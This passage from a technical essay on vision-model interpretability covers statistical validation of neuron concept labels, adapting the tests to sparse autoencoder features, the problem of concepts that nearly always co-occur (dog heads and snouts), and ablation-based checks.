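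Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, used 70% of their images to select neurons and create labels, and the other 30% to test the labels. They studied classifiers of plants, weeds and crop diseases, using small image patches that mostly showed background. Their labels describe measured properties of a patch, such as its edges or texture, instead of naming objects. They tested the labels with Cliff's delta and the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks the activations from two groups of images together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher than expected by chance.

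Of 48,013 pairs of neurons and properties, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. At a significance level of 5%, about 2,400 would pass by chance if none of the associations were real, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the passes. The pass rate averaged 40.2% in the middle layers studied and 12.0% in the deepest. This drop seems plausible, since simple measurements of texture may not capture what later layers detect.

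Testing on separate images guards against a label that fits only the images it came from. But if the separate images come from the same dataset, they contain the same correlations. In the invented dataset, "head" would have a Cliff's delta of about 0.99 for a pure snout detector. A rank test would also give an extremely small p-value, but this would be evidence only that the association is real.

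Measured properties could be more useful for testing whether a unit detects fur. A researcher could measure the texture in images of rugs, coats and cushions, then check whether the unit's activation rises with it. Because none of these images contains a dog, a strong relationship would be hard to explain if the unit detected dog heads. Dalal and colleagues didn't run this kind of controlled comparison, but their measurements would make it possible without anyone judging by eye what counts as "furry".

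### Testing features from sparse autoencoders

Much work on vision models in 2025 and 2026 names features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. In a simple version, the activation of feature j is

f_j(x) = max(0, w_j · a(x) + b_j),

where a(x) is the list of activations in one layer at one position, w_j is a list of learned weights and b_j is a constant. SAIA's method works with any vision model that assigns scores to images, so an agent of this kind could test the feature by reading f_j in place of a classifier's score.

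Some of the cut-offs need to change, however, because a sparse feature is inactive on most images. If a feature is active on 0.5% of images, both its median and its 99th percentile are 0, so the ratio that Ji and colleagues use to screen units is undefined. The threshold T for the activation rate is also 0, so any activation on a generated image, however small, would count as a success. A better threshold would be based on the feature's non-zero activations, such as their median.

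Sparse autoencoders can separate unrelated things that share a neuron, as Gorton's work on InceptionV1 suggests, but they aren't designed to separate things that nearly always occur together. They are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations accurately from few active features. If heads and snouts appear together in 99% of cases, one feature for both usually gives a lower training loss than two. A feature whose top images all show dog heads therefore needs the same tests as mixed4b:409, including tests with images of lone snouts and of heads with hidden snouts.

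The human studies of 2026 suggest how to make these tests stricter. A vision-language model could locate a feature in new photographs, as Colin's team asked people to do, or predict how active the feature is on each part of a photograph, as in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. It could do both tasks for thousands of features, but it would have to work from the written label alone. If it also saw the feature's top images, it could succeed by matching their appearance.

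Researchers can also test a feature by subtracting its contribution from the layer and running the rest of the network. This shows what later layers use the feature for, which generated images can't show. If removing a supposed head feature lowers the scores of all dog breeds, the network was using something related to dogs. But removing a snout feature would probably lower the same scores, so deciding whether the feature detects heads or snouts still requires images that show one without the other.
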